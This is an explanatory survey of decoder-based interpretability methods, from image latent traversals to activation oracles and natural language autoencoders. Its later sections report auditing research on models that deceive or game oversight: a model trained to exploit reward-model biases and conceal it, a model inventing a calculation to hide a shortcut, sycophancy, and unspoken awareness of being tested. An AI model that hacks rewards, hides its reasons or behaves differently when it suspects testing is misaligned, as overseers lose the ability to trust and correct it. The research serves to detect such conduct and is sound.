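Let $E$ be the part of a trained network up to the layer of interest, so that $E(x)$ is the activation for the input $x$. Researchers freeze the network, collect activations for many inputs, and train a decoder $D$ to reconstruct each input from its activation, for example by minimizing

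$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

One way to interpret coordinate $j$ of an activation $h$ is to add a step $\delta$ to it and compare the decoder's output $D(h + \delta e_j)$ with $D(h)$, where $e_j$ is 1 at position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Comparing with $D(h)$ instead of the original input keeps most of the decoder's reconstruction errors out of the comparison.

The toy network's hidden layer, $h_1 = t + a$ and $h_2 = t - a$, can be decoded exactly with $t = (h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $a = (h_1 - h_2)/2$. The activation $(8, -2)$ decodes to $t = 3$ and $a = 5$. Raising $h_1$ by 2 gives $(10, -2)$, which decodes to $t = 4$ and $a = 6$, a hotter and older patient. Like a probe, the decoder recovers age from this layer even though the network does not use age.

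Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues (2017), in *Deep adversarial neural decoding*, applied the procedure to a face-recognition network, VGG-Face, as part of a project to reconstruct faces from brain scans. They reduced the 4,096 activations at its fourteenth layer to 699 components with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They then trained a decoder on about 200,000 portraits and varied each of the first few components from its minimum to its maximum. Judging by eye, they found that the first component seemed to control gender, the second hair colour and complexion, the third age, and the fourth facial expression.

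### Variants

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every latent coordinate, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random draw from the normal distributions these define. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard normal. A latent traversal changes one coordinate step by step and decodes each result.

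Inspecting traversals by eye takes too long when there are many coordinates. Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, automated the process for a VAE that supplies latent vectors to a self-driving car's steering controller. Their tool shifts each coordinate two standard deviations above and below its value, decodes both vectors, and subtracts one image from the other. It keeps the top 10% of pixels in the difference image and labels them with a segmentation model, for instance as road or vehicle. It also runs the steering controller on the shifted vectors to measure how the steering command changes.

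The labels should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the traversal uses the standard deviation that the encoder outputs for that image, and training teaches the decoder to rebuild the same image from draws within this range. The traversal therefore stays mostly within variation that the decoder has learned to ignore. Second, the tool rescales every difference image to a maximum of 1 before it picks the top pixels, so a coordinate with an imperceptible effect can still get a label.

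*LIONETS* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021) uses a decoder to improve on the neighbours that LIME samples. LIME can only delete words, so a six-word message has just $2^6 = 64$ possible neighbours. LioNets makes its neighbours in the network's second-to-last layer. For each coordinate, it adds weak, normal and strong random noise in turn and keeps the results within the range seen in training. If the user wants more neighbours, it adds weak noise to random sets of coordinates. The decoder then turns each neighbour into an input. Like LIME, LioNets fits a weighted linear surrogate, but it bases the weights on distances between activations.

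Decoded neighbours can contain new words, so the surrogate also has coefficients for words missing from the message. In one experiment, the network gave a comment a 46% probability of being hate speech, which rose to 62% when Mollas and colleagues replaced an unknown word with "muslims".

Overall, LioNets predicted the effects of changes no better than LIME. Across four tasks, an average of 36.0% of its feature scores incorrectly predicted how the output would respond to a change in the feature, compared with 35.7% for LIME. Gradient times input, which needs no decoder, did better in all three tasks where it could run. LioNets' surrogates matched the network's outputs more closely than LIME's, but the two methods build different neighbourhoods, and the match may be closer partly because the output varied little among the decoded inputs.

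The decoder also limits which words the surrogate can identify as important. When reconstructing one held-out text message, the decoder dropped "each", "even", "never" and "reason", and added "for", "it" and "the". If "never" is missing from every decoded neighbour, the surrogate gives it a coefficient of zero, however strongly the network responds to it.

In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) replace the network's own coordinates with more meaningful ones. They train an invertible network $T$ that converts an activation into several groups of numbers, called factors. Each factor stands for a named concept, except a residual factor that holds everything else. Because $T$ is invertible, a user can change one factor and convert the result back into an activation without losing information.

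The training data are pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. For a pair with activations $h$ and $h'$ that share concept $F$, the loss is

$$\sum_k \lVert T_k(h)\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq F} \lVert T_k(h')\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert T_F(h') - \rho\,T_F(h)\rVert^2}{1 - \rho^2} - \log|J(h)| - \log|J(h')|$$

The first two terms keep the factors close to zero, as in a standard normal distribution. The third pulls the two values of the shared factor together, where $\rho$ is the correlation they should have. $|J|$ measures how much $T$ expands the space around an activation, and including it stops $T$ from shrinking everything to zero.

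In one test, Esser and colleagues combined the species factor of one animal photograph with the residual factor of another. The decoded image showed an animal of the first photograph's species with the gaze direction of the animal in the second.

### What decoding avoids and what it assumes

Decoding doesn't require choosing a baseline or dividing the output among input features, and it can show properties that don't belong to particular pixels, as well as what those properties change into. A heat map for the classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" could only highlight regions, but a decoded traversal could show the whole picture losing its brown tint.

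This method requires the user to assume that each coordinate corresponds to one property, that the decoded details come from the activation, and that the network could produce the changed activation. Good reconstruction does not guarantee any of these assumptions.

### Arbitrary axes

Suppose a latent space stores an object's size in $z_1$ and its colour in $z_2$, and the two are independent with standard normal distributions. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives new coordinates:

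$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

A new decoder can rotate $u_1$ and $u_2$ back to $z_1$ and $z_2$ and then do what the old one did, so every reconstruction stays the same. The new coordinates are also independent and standard normal. But since $z_1 = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2 = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt2$, a unit step in $u_1$ raises both size and colour by $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. A traversal would show the object growing and changing colour together, as if the two were a single property. The toy network's hidden layer has the same problem, because its coordinates are a rotated and stretched version of temperature and age.

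Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates follows one underlying factor of the data. For any latent vector $z$ with a probability density and at least two independent coordinates, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$ almost everywhere. They exist even for distributions that change shape under rotation, such as the uniform distribution on a square.

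One can therefore describe the same images as generated from either $z$ or $f(z)$. A method given only the images cannot tell the two descriptions apart, and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. The theorem covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right solution, although nothing guarantees this without assumptions about both the model and the data.

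Locatello and colleagues also tested how often such luck occurs. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors, using six VAE methods designed for disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. When they changed both the dataset and the measure, the settings that worked best before the change matched or beat a random choice only 55% of the time.

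Principal component analysis does not solve the problem. If size and colour have equal variance and are even slightly correlated, the principal components lie at 45 degrees to the size and colour axes. This may be why the second component found by Güçlütürk and colleagues changed both hair colour and complexion, which are correlated in people. The invertible network avoids the problem for named concepts because the image pairs supply the missing information, but the axes within each factor are still arbitrary.

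### Details that the decoder supplies

A decoder has to output a complete image even if the activation doesn't determine all of it. Under squared error, the best possible decoder returns the average of all the inputs that share an activation:

$$D^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid E(x) = h\,]$$

Suppose an encoder records only an object's shape, and in the training data 90% of circles are red and the rest blue, while 90% of squares are blue and the rest red. The decoder then draws every circle in a mixture of nine parts red to one part blue. Moving the shape coordinate from circle to square turns the picture from reddish to bluish. A viewer would conclude that the encoding represents colour, although it contains no information about colour beyond what the shape implies.

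Sharper images can make invented details harder to notice. Güçlütürk and colleagues trained their decoder partly to produce faces that a second network could not tell from photographs. This training favours one definite colour over a mixture, so an invented detail looks as crisp as a real one.

Esser and colleagues published a traversal that shows a correlation of this kind. They trained an invertible network on an autoencoder for celebrity portraits. To find a direction for beardiness, they subtracted the average representation of faces without beards from the average for faces with beards. They then moved four faces along this direction. In three of the four, the person's gender changed as the beard grew, which they attribute to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data.

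The correlation between beards and gender can enter through the direction or the decoder. Most bearded faces in the data belong to men, so the difference between the averages includes gender as well as beards. The decoder was trained on few images of bearded women, so it might produce a man's face even if the direction contained only the beard. The images alone do not show which of these happened, and neither would mean that the autoencoder cannot represent beards and gender separately.

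### Activations that no input produces

Changing one coordinate while holding the others fixed can produce a combination of values that never occurs. Suppose a network stores an object's orientation as a point on a circle, with coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. An object at angle 0 has the activation $(1, 0)$. Setting the first coordinate to 0 gives $(0, 0)$, the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no orientation. The decoder will still return a picture, but its training did not constrain what that picture shows.

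Straight lines between two real activations can also leave the region that real inputs occupy. When Esser and colleagues decoded points along such lines in an autoencoder's latent space, the images showed ghosting from both endpoints. Straight lines in the space of their invertible network mapped to curves in the original latent space, and points along those curves decoded to normal images.

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, test changes by decoding the new latent vector and encoding the result again. The composite function $r(z) = E(D(z))$ tends to return a vector to the region of real activations. If a change to one coordinate comes back as a change to two, the decoder does not treat them as independent. To measure this, they replace coordinate $j$ with a random draw, which gives $z^{(j)}$, and compute

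$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|r_k(z^{(j)}) - r_k(z)\big|^2$$

Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have a mean squared difference of 2, so $M_{jj}$ is close to 1 if the encoder fully recovers the change. It is close to 0 if the decoder ignores the coordinate. When $j$ and $k$ differ, $M_{jk}$ measures how much a change to coordinate $j$ also moves coordinate $k$.

Leeb and colleagues applied this method to a VAE with 24 latent coordinates trained on 3D-Shapes, a collection of artificial images of simple objects. Coordinate 4 was correlated with the object's size, and a standard disentanglement measure scored it as partly responsible for size. But changing coordinate 20 altered both the size and coordinate 4, while changing coordinate 4 did not alter coordinate 20. They conclude that coordinate 20 controls size in the decoded images and that coordinate 4 is only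 correlated with size. A probe trained on coordinate 4 would have predicted size, but changing that coordinate would not have made the object bigger.

These tools examine one axis or one pair of axes at a time, so they can miss structure in other directions. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that their experiments focused on artificial datasets and that mapping the region of real activations would take a lot of computation for large image generators.

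### Uneven decoders

How much a decoded picture changes depends on the decoder as well as on the activation. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Information Is Not Implementation*, measured this for decoders that rebuild images from three frozen encoders (DINOv2-B, SigLIP2-B and MAE-B). Each encoder represents an image as 256 vectors of 768 numbers. They sorted the directions in this space into twelve bands by how much real activations vary along them. They then perturbed the activations within one band at a time, typically by 1% of the activation's size, and measured the mean squared pixel change over 250 images.

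They also tested a direction that carries no information, the one that raises all 768 numbers in an activation equally. The encoders' final step makes these numbers average zero, so no image moves an activation in that direction. The table gives the effects of equally large perturbations, relative to the effect in the highest-variance band.

| Encoder | Noise in decoder training | Lowest-variance band | Direction no image uses |
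|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 0 | 51 | 1.7 |
| DINOv2-B | 1.0 | 13 | 0.04 |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.8 | 42 | 0.02 |
| MAE-B | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.002 |

Moving along the unused direction changed the first decoder's picture more than moving along the directions in which real activations vary most. Ranking directions by their visible effect would therefore have given the unused direction a high rank. A decoder trained on noisy activations from the same encoder barely responded to the unused direction, so the sensitivity came from the first decoder, not from DINOv2-B.

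The ratios also depend on the step size. With perturbations four times as large, the figure of 51 fell to 27. For some images, the decoded picture changed so abruptly that its exact rate of change was up to ten times the average rate over a 1% step. Large-step traversals and gradient-based analyses can therefore rank the same directions differently.

Steps of equal length also differ in how realistic they are. In the least varied direction of DINOv2-B's lowest band, a 1% perturbation is about half a standard deviation of the real activations, but in the highest band it is less than 3% of a standard deviation. Scaling each step to the spread of real activations makes the comparison fairer, although it does not correct for the decoder's sensitivity.

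### Feature visualization

Feature visualization also produces images from a network's internals, but without a trained decoder. It searches for an input that excites one unit $u$ as strongly as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x u(x)$$

The search usually starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient of the unit's activation, with extra terms that favour smoother or more natural images. For a unit that responds to birds, the result might be a pattern of feathers. Feature visualizations often look unlike any photograph. Some versions search through the codes of an image generator instead of the pixels, which makes the images more realistic, but the generator, like any decoder, can then supply details itself and make an image look too much like its training data.

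Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes these images as it does photographs. They used the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because each unit there is known to stand for one class. For every earlier layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a class's visualization and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

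In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. The activations for a visualization of a cat were no closer to those for a photograph of a cat than the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the mismatch extended to layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. The test covers only one network and one visualization method, but it shows that a visualization can excite the right unit while activating earlier layers differently than photographs do. The patterns in it may therefore not be the ones that excite the unit in photographs.

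They also proved that knowing where a unit's activation is highest and lowest guarantees very little about its behaviour elsewhere, even for a linear unit. Suppose two units compute $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ from inputs between 0 and 1. Both are highest at $(1, 1)$ and lowest at $(0, 0)$, so they have identical visualizations, but at $(1, 0)$ the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. The theorem shows that for arbitrary neural networks, no method of predicting activations from the visualization is guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about which of those two values a new input's activation is closer to.

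This is a worst-case result, and real units may behave more regularly. Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that their visualizations showed unrelated pictures, while their behaviour on photographs barely changed. They recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with real images that activate the unit.

### Checking a decoded explanation

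The simplest check is to reconstruct inputs that the decoder did not see in training. Mollas and colleagues trained their hate speech decoder on both the training and test comments because the dataset was small, so its accurate reconstructions of test comments don't show that it works on new ones. A low average error can also hide invented details. In the example with the coloured shapes, a decoder that guesses colour from shape is right for 90% of objects. Testing it only on blue circles and red squares would reveal that it is guessing.

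Training several decoders on the same activations shows which changes in the decoded picture depend on the decoder. The decoders should differ in random seed and loss, and some should train on noisy activations. If two decoders produce different pictures from the same changed activation, at least one is adding something that the activation does not determine. Agreement is weaker evidence that the activation determines the picture, because decoders trained on the same images learn the same correlations. Training one decoder on images with randomly recoloured objects would be more informative.

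Re-encoding can be used with any frozen network that has a decoder back to its input space. The user feeds the decoded image $D(h + \delta e_j)$ back into the network and checks that coordinate $j$ has moved by about $\delta$ and the others have not changed. This can expose activations that no input produces, such as the centre of the circle. But if the encoder discards colour, the check cannot detect a colour that the decoder added, because every colour gives the same activation. It also cannot detect rotated axes, since re-encoding returns the same rotated coordinates that were decoded.

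A user can detect both of those failures without a decoder by making inputs that differ in only one known property and checking how the activation moves. If recolouring a circle leaves the activation unchanged, the layer does not represent colour, and if enlarging it moves two coordinates, neither is a pure size coordinate. Esser and colleagues used handwritten digits in random colours, so a digit's shape gave no clue to its colour. For a network that recognizes faces, a researcher could add beards to photographs of women and men and check whether the activations move along the supposed beard direction without also moving towards the average male face.

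## Decoders that describe activations in words

Researchers train one language model, the reader, to describe another's activations or answer questions about them. A description of how the other model interpreted its input would be more useful to an auditor than a reconstruction of that input, which would mostly return text the auditor already has.

The decoder can take an activation as input because a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector before processing it. An activation from a copy of the same model has the same length as those vectors, so researchers can insert it in place of a token's vector and follow it with a question in plain English. Patchscopes, a 2024 method, does this with a copy that has not been trained for this task. But activations from the middle layers differ from the token vectors the copy normally receives, so its answers are often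 poor.

### Readers trained on known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a reader, itself a copy of Llama, to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3 8B. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote 16,732 training examples in which an instruction determines the right answer. In a typical example, an instruction tells the model to talk like a pirate, a user asks what colour the sky is, and the reader has to answer a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" Pan and colleagues often gave the reader only the activations for the user's question, so that it could not simply copy the instruction. These activations still contain information about the instruction, because a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

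In the test, the reader received activations from a phrase that mentions, say, a basketball player, and had to name the sport he plays. None of the test questions appeared in the training data. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the first 15 layers.

| Question | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| A food's country | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
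| An athlete's position | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| An athlete's sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| A product's company | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| A star's constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

The reader has an advantage over the probes because it can use its own knowledge. If it recovers the name "LeBron James" from the activation, it can work out the sport even if the activation contained nothing about basketball. A second test is harder to pass using prior knowledge. Pan and colleagues secretly told the model to play a famous scientist and gave the reader only the activations for the user's messages. The reader's accuracy in identifying the scientist was 18.7 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4 working from the written conversation.

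Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on about a million examples of three kinds. They reused Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, and turned seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the remaining examples, which made up more than half, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. Any text can supply such examples without labels. An activation $v$ enters the oracle after its second layer, where the oracle adds it to the vector $h$ of a placeholder token:

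$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so the same oracle can read activations of very different sizes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on questions whose answers were absent from the text, so an oracle could not succeed just by recovering the words around the activation. In one test, twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that follow hidden coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles did worse when researchers had trained a model on facts about fictional people. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, they answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35%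 for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle doesn't show what in the activation led to its answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder to turn each token's activation into a readable list of the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder then answers questions from these lists alone. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot tailor the lists to the question.

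The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations for the last 16, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16 tokens. The encoder then stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about the target's assumptions about a user, such as marital status. The training labels come from conversations in which the target's answers to several questions were consistent with the same assumption.

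In one test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers and gave it the answers as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation, while the decoder usually revealed the shortcut. But the decoder did best without the 16-concept limit, and removing that limit also removes the readable list of concepts.

The list is most useful for checking a surprising answer. Llama's refusals of 50 harmful requests typically cited the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers cited legal liability. For 48 of the requests, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. This only weakly supports the legal liability answers, because that description also covers full stops and references to future events, and such a broad concept might be active for many harmless requests too.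 Another answer has better evidence. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and in about 30% of cases the decoder mentioned times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time, and earlier research found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, argues that researchers should value such sparse lists because people can inspect them, whether or not the lists solve superposition. He also suggests rewarding a decoder for how well people can predict the target model's behavior after reading the decoder's answers.

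### What the known answers leave out

The labels in these datasets describe a conversation rather than the activations it produces, so training rewards the decoder for guessing when the activations it receives contain no trace of the answer. Pan and colleagues identified this risk. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues concluded in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that many of the LatentQA answers are probably hard to retrieve from the activations. The questions are also about what a prompt specified, while auditors usually want to know about a model's reasoning.

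The wording of a question can change the result. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. In one case, they replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question asking whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern, which suggests an answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, one oracle was right only 50% of the time. But when cases were ranked by the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No", a random sycophantic case came above a random honest one 83% of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a precaution for questions with two options, which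 is to ask in both orders and average the results.

An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that, as any model could that had read it. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call this text inversion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. To rule it out, they gave Qwen3 32B puzzles with or without a crucial fact, then spliced neutral phrases from its reasoning about the complete puzzles into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. An oracle that received the activations for those phrases should have answered differently when the fact was missing, but it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. The activations of such short phrases may not have carried the difference. On sycophancy, however, the oracle received activations from the whole reply and still ranked a random sycophantic case above an honest one only 60% of the time, compared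 with 77% for a probe. The probe's figure is probably too high, because Jakkli and colleagues measured it on the probe's training data. Their conference abstract, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future tests also run the oracle without any activation, to show what it can answer from its own knowledge.

To fix this, Bauer and colleagues take the answers from what the model writes next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that can't be answered from the text of the first part but plausibly could be from its activations. On a collection of tests where 0 is chance, replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading five layers instead of one, training on the target's own writing and inserting the activations more strongly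 raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal and say the main improvement is that the new oracles are easier to use.

They also recommend asking the decoder repeatedly. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the same kind of task. Agreement over twenty samples was the best calibrated for free-text answers. If an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, it is better to have the oracle score each one.

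### How natural language autoencoders work

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained a decoder without questions or known answers. Their natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, scores a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

The two models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, are both copies of the target model, but the reconstructor is cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. The verbalizer is prompted to describe a vector, with the activation $h$, suitably scaled, in place of one token in the prompt. It generates a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor takes $z$ as input and applies a learned linear map, plus a constant, to its activation at the last token to produce the rebuilt activation $R(z)$. Neither model receives the text that originally produced $h$.

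An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one, instructing it to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The summaries are Claude's guesses about what a model would be processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

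After the warm start, training no longer uses Claude's summaries. Each step of the main training goes as follows:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record activations from one layer, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description, which gives an error $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$.
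4. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write the descriptions with the smaller errors, and the reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on all of them.

Suppose four descriptions of one activation have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average error is 0.3, so training makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely. This is reinforcement learning, with the negative error as the reward. Ordinary gradient training would not work for the verbalizer, because a gradient cannot pass through a choice between words.

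Nothing in the reward requires readable English. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. A penalty therefore discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the language it used after the warm start. In Bazzani and Mossing (2026), *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, who follow the same recipe for the small open model Qwen3 8B, the verbalizer $V$ in effect maximizes

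$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(V \,\Vert\, V_{\text{start}}\big), \qquad \beta = 0.01$$

The KL divergence is zero if $V$ gives every text the same probability as the warm-started verbalizer $V_{\text{start}}$, and it grows as $V$ favours text that $V_{\text{start}}$ would rarely write. The penalty didn't stop the writing in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions from getting steadily worse. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the two models were probably not using a private code.

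The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%.

### Russian replies and a hidden objective

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker.

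This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. A prediction about the training data is good evidence because someone can check it without trusting the descriptions. But the developers selected this success story, so it does not show how often leads from the descriptions turn out to be false. Some descriptions contain invented details, so the developers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

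A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training included synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

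According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the autoencoder found this root cause 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder did not help agents find significantly more habits. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, they found it quickly and the autoencoder made no difference.

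The autoencoder's own training data did not mention the study, but both of its parts started as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights already contained information about the study. A description that names the study may therefore draw on the verbalizer's weights as well as on the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find out what information the model has learned, but it weakens the result as evidence that the descriptions are faithful to particular activations. The choice of layer also helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer where earlier research had located the relevant concept, and descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

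### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes it as a test and changes its behavior as a result. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also recognize one without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a language model check whether each description referred to a test. They counted a response as aware if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model agreed with them on 97%.

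The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% rate as an approximate noise level. Measured awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

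The researchers checked this measurement with three changes that should affect whether the model suspects a test:

- **Evaluations and real use.** Measured awareness was generally higher on evaluations than on real conversations.
- **Steering.** They computed the difference between the activations for a prompt that announces a test and those for a similar prompt that does not. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
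- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result shows that the verbalizer responds to a direction associated with being tested, but it does not show that the model suspected a test before steering. The other two changes alter the text as well as how the model interprets it, so a verbalizer that recovered enough of the text to recognize a benchmark question would produce the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with a model that reads the whole conversation, because the verbalizer receives only a single activation, but they accept that it could infer more than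 the activation contains.

Even if the measurement does track the model's suspicion, a result of 26% does not mean that the model gave a 26% probability to being tested, or that it recognized a test in 26% of cases. Suppose each description has a probability $p$ of mentioning a test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ descriptions does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.6\%$ and $n = 50$, this is 26%. For the same model, it would be 6% with 10 tokens and 70% with 200. The measure can also be too low. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned suspecting a test more often than the descriptions did, because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where it did so. Even descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations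 or conditions.

### Results since May 2026

Anthropic has kept using the method in its audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned. An autoencoder does not have to be retrained for every new version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on the original model still explained nearly as much variance after the model was lightly fine-tuned.

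*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes activations in phrases without training a model to read them. The method uses an existing tool to find single words associated with an activation, such as "black", and has the model extend them into candidate phrases, such as "black hole". It then computes a vector for each phrase and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the activation, so a phrase cannot rank highly just because it is a likely continuation. The paper tests the method on sentences whose completion depends on an unstated concept. For example, a model needs the concept of a black hole to answer "event horizon" when a sentence asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Across 2,400 such sentences and five models, the unstated concept was among the top ten phrases 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on which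 tool supplied the first words, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that used a fixed list of concepts.

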